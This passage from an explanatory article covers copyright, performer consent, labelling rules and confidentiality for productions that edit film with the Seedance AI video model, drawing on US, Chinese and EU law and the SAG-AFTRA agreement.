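| Green-screen edit | The filmed performance | Strong for the performance, weak for the generated setting |
| Keyed actors over a generated background | The original footage | Strongest for the actors, weak for the background |

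The coarse white model is the hardest case. Nobody can own a cylinder or the idea of circling two people, but a grey animation that combines staging, framing and timing over ten seconds can be an original work. The studio could argue that viewers see this work in the finished shot. An opponent could reply that the animation is a detailed instruction, like a prompt. Even if the studio won, its copyright would cover the staging but not the face or raincoat that Seedance generated.

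Green-screen footage has a stronger claim to copyright, because the camera operator and director have already made a copyrightable recording. But Seedance redraws every pixel, and the Copyright Office's registration of *Rose Enigma* refers to unaltered human authorship, so a court might ask how much of the recorded performance survived the edit. A production that keys the actors instead can point to their original pixels. It should keep the source footage in either case. Copyright in that footage usually belongs to the production company under its contracts, not to the actor.

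Later US rulings haven't answered these questions. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 that a work needs a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author, so the court didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute. Jason Allen's 2024 lawsuit over an image that took at least 624 prompts raises that question more directly.

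Chinese courts have been more willing to protect generated pictures. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an image made with Stable Diffusion because the user had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings to express his own idea. But a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a claim over AI-generated chair designs in 2025 because it found too little original human input. The Beijing Internet Court also ruled against a user who couldn't provide records of how he had made his image.

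For a film meant for both countries, the records that help an artist revise a shot also support a copyright claim, especially if they are dated and include rejected versions and an editor's manual changes.

### What performers have agreed to

An actor who passes ByteDance's face check has proved who they are, but they may not have agreed to every change the director wants. That depends on their contract.

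SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film and television agreement with the US studios distinguishes between altering a recorded performance and creating a new one. A producer needs the actor's consent to make a digital replica perform material that the actor didn't film. The consent must be clear, and the contract must include a reasonably specific description of the intended use. The producer must also pay the actor based on the work the replica replaces.

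Alterations don't need this consent if the picture and sound remain substantially as scripted, performed or recorded. The agreement allows changes for purposes such as wardrobe, timing and continuity, and lets producers adjust lip movements for a foreign language.

Under these rules, putting a new roof behind Ines and Daniel would probably count as an ordinary effect, as would changing Ines's mouth to fit the German line. If Seedance used her portrait and voice to generate a scene she never played, the production would need her consent. Putting her face on a stunt performer's movement could also require her consent, and the stunt performer's contract would matter too.

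Accidental changes are harder to classify. If an edit replaces Ines's frightened expression with a smile nobody asked for, the performance may no longer be substantially the one she gave. Checking her face frame by frame protects the actor as well as the film.

The 2023 agreement ran until 30 June 2026, so a new production should check the terms that replaced it. Productions also need written consent from non-union actors. For an AI edit, that consent should state which service will be used, what kinds of change are allowed and whether the production may reuse the actor's face or voice in another project.

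### Labels on generated video

China's labelling rules, in effect since 1 September 2025, require a visible label on realistic generated video and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The national standard specifies a notice of at least two seconds at the start, with text at least 5 per cent of the picture's shorter side in height, or 54 pixels in a 1080p clip.

A service may supply a clip without the visible label if the user requests it and accepts responsibility for labelling. It must keep a record of this for at least six months. Zhu and colleagues switched watermarking off in the Seedance 2.5 API, so the API can produce clips without a watermark. A production that uses such a clip and publishes in China must still declare that the video is AI-generated, and nobody may maliciously remove the labels.

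The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated output so that software can detect it. Since 2 August 2026, it has also required people who publish deepfakes professionally to disclose them. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or altered material that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. A green-screen edit that shows a real actor in a convincing but invented place might qualify.

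For a film or other work that is evidently creative or fictional, the disclosure only has to say that such material exists, in a way that doesn't spoil the viewing. A line in the credits may be enough, but an advertisement that shows a real footballer scoring an invented goal would need a more prominent notice. Re-encoding a clip in an editing program can strip its metadata, so the final export needs to be checked to confirm the metadata is still there.

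### Uploading confidential footage

An unreleased film or car design can leak through any company that stores it. When a production uses Seedance through a reseller, the footage may pass through the reseller's systems as well as ByteDance's, and both companies' terms apply.

The terms for consumer apps can be very broad. CapCut's June 2025 terms gave the company a perpetual, worldwide and transferable licence to use and modify what users uploaded, which is hard to reconcile with a studio's promise to keep footage secret. Dreamina belongs to CapCut, so a production should read its current terms before uploading anything confidential.

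Business contracts are usually narrower, but the production should have written answers to a few questions before it uploads a take:

- Does the service use uploads or results to train models?
- How long does it keep them, including verified actors' files, and can the production delete them?
- In which countries does it store them, and which other companies can see them?
- Can its staff view the footage when a filter flags a request?

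A contractor also needs its client's permission, since many studio contracts restrict outside services. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the production can upload less. A white model of an empty roof reveals very little about the film, and the keyed footage of the actors can stay on the studio's own computers. This doesn't work for a fine white model of an unreleased car, because the shape itself is the secret. Rendering the car conventionally or running an open model in-house is safer.
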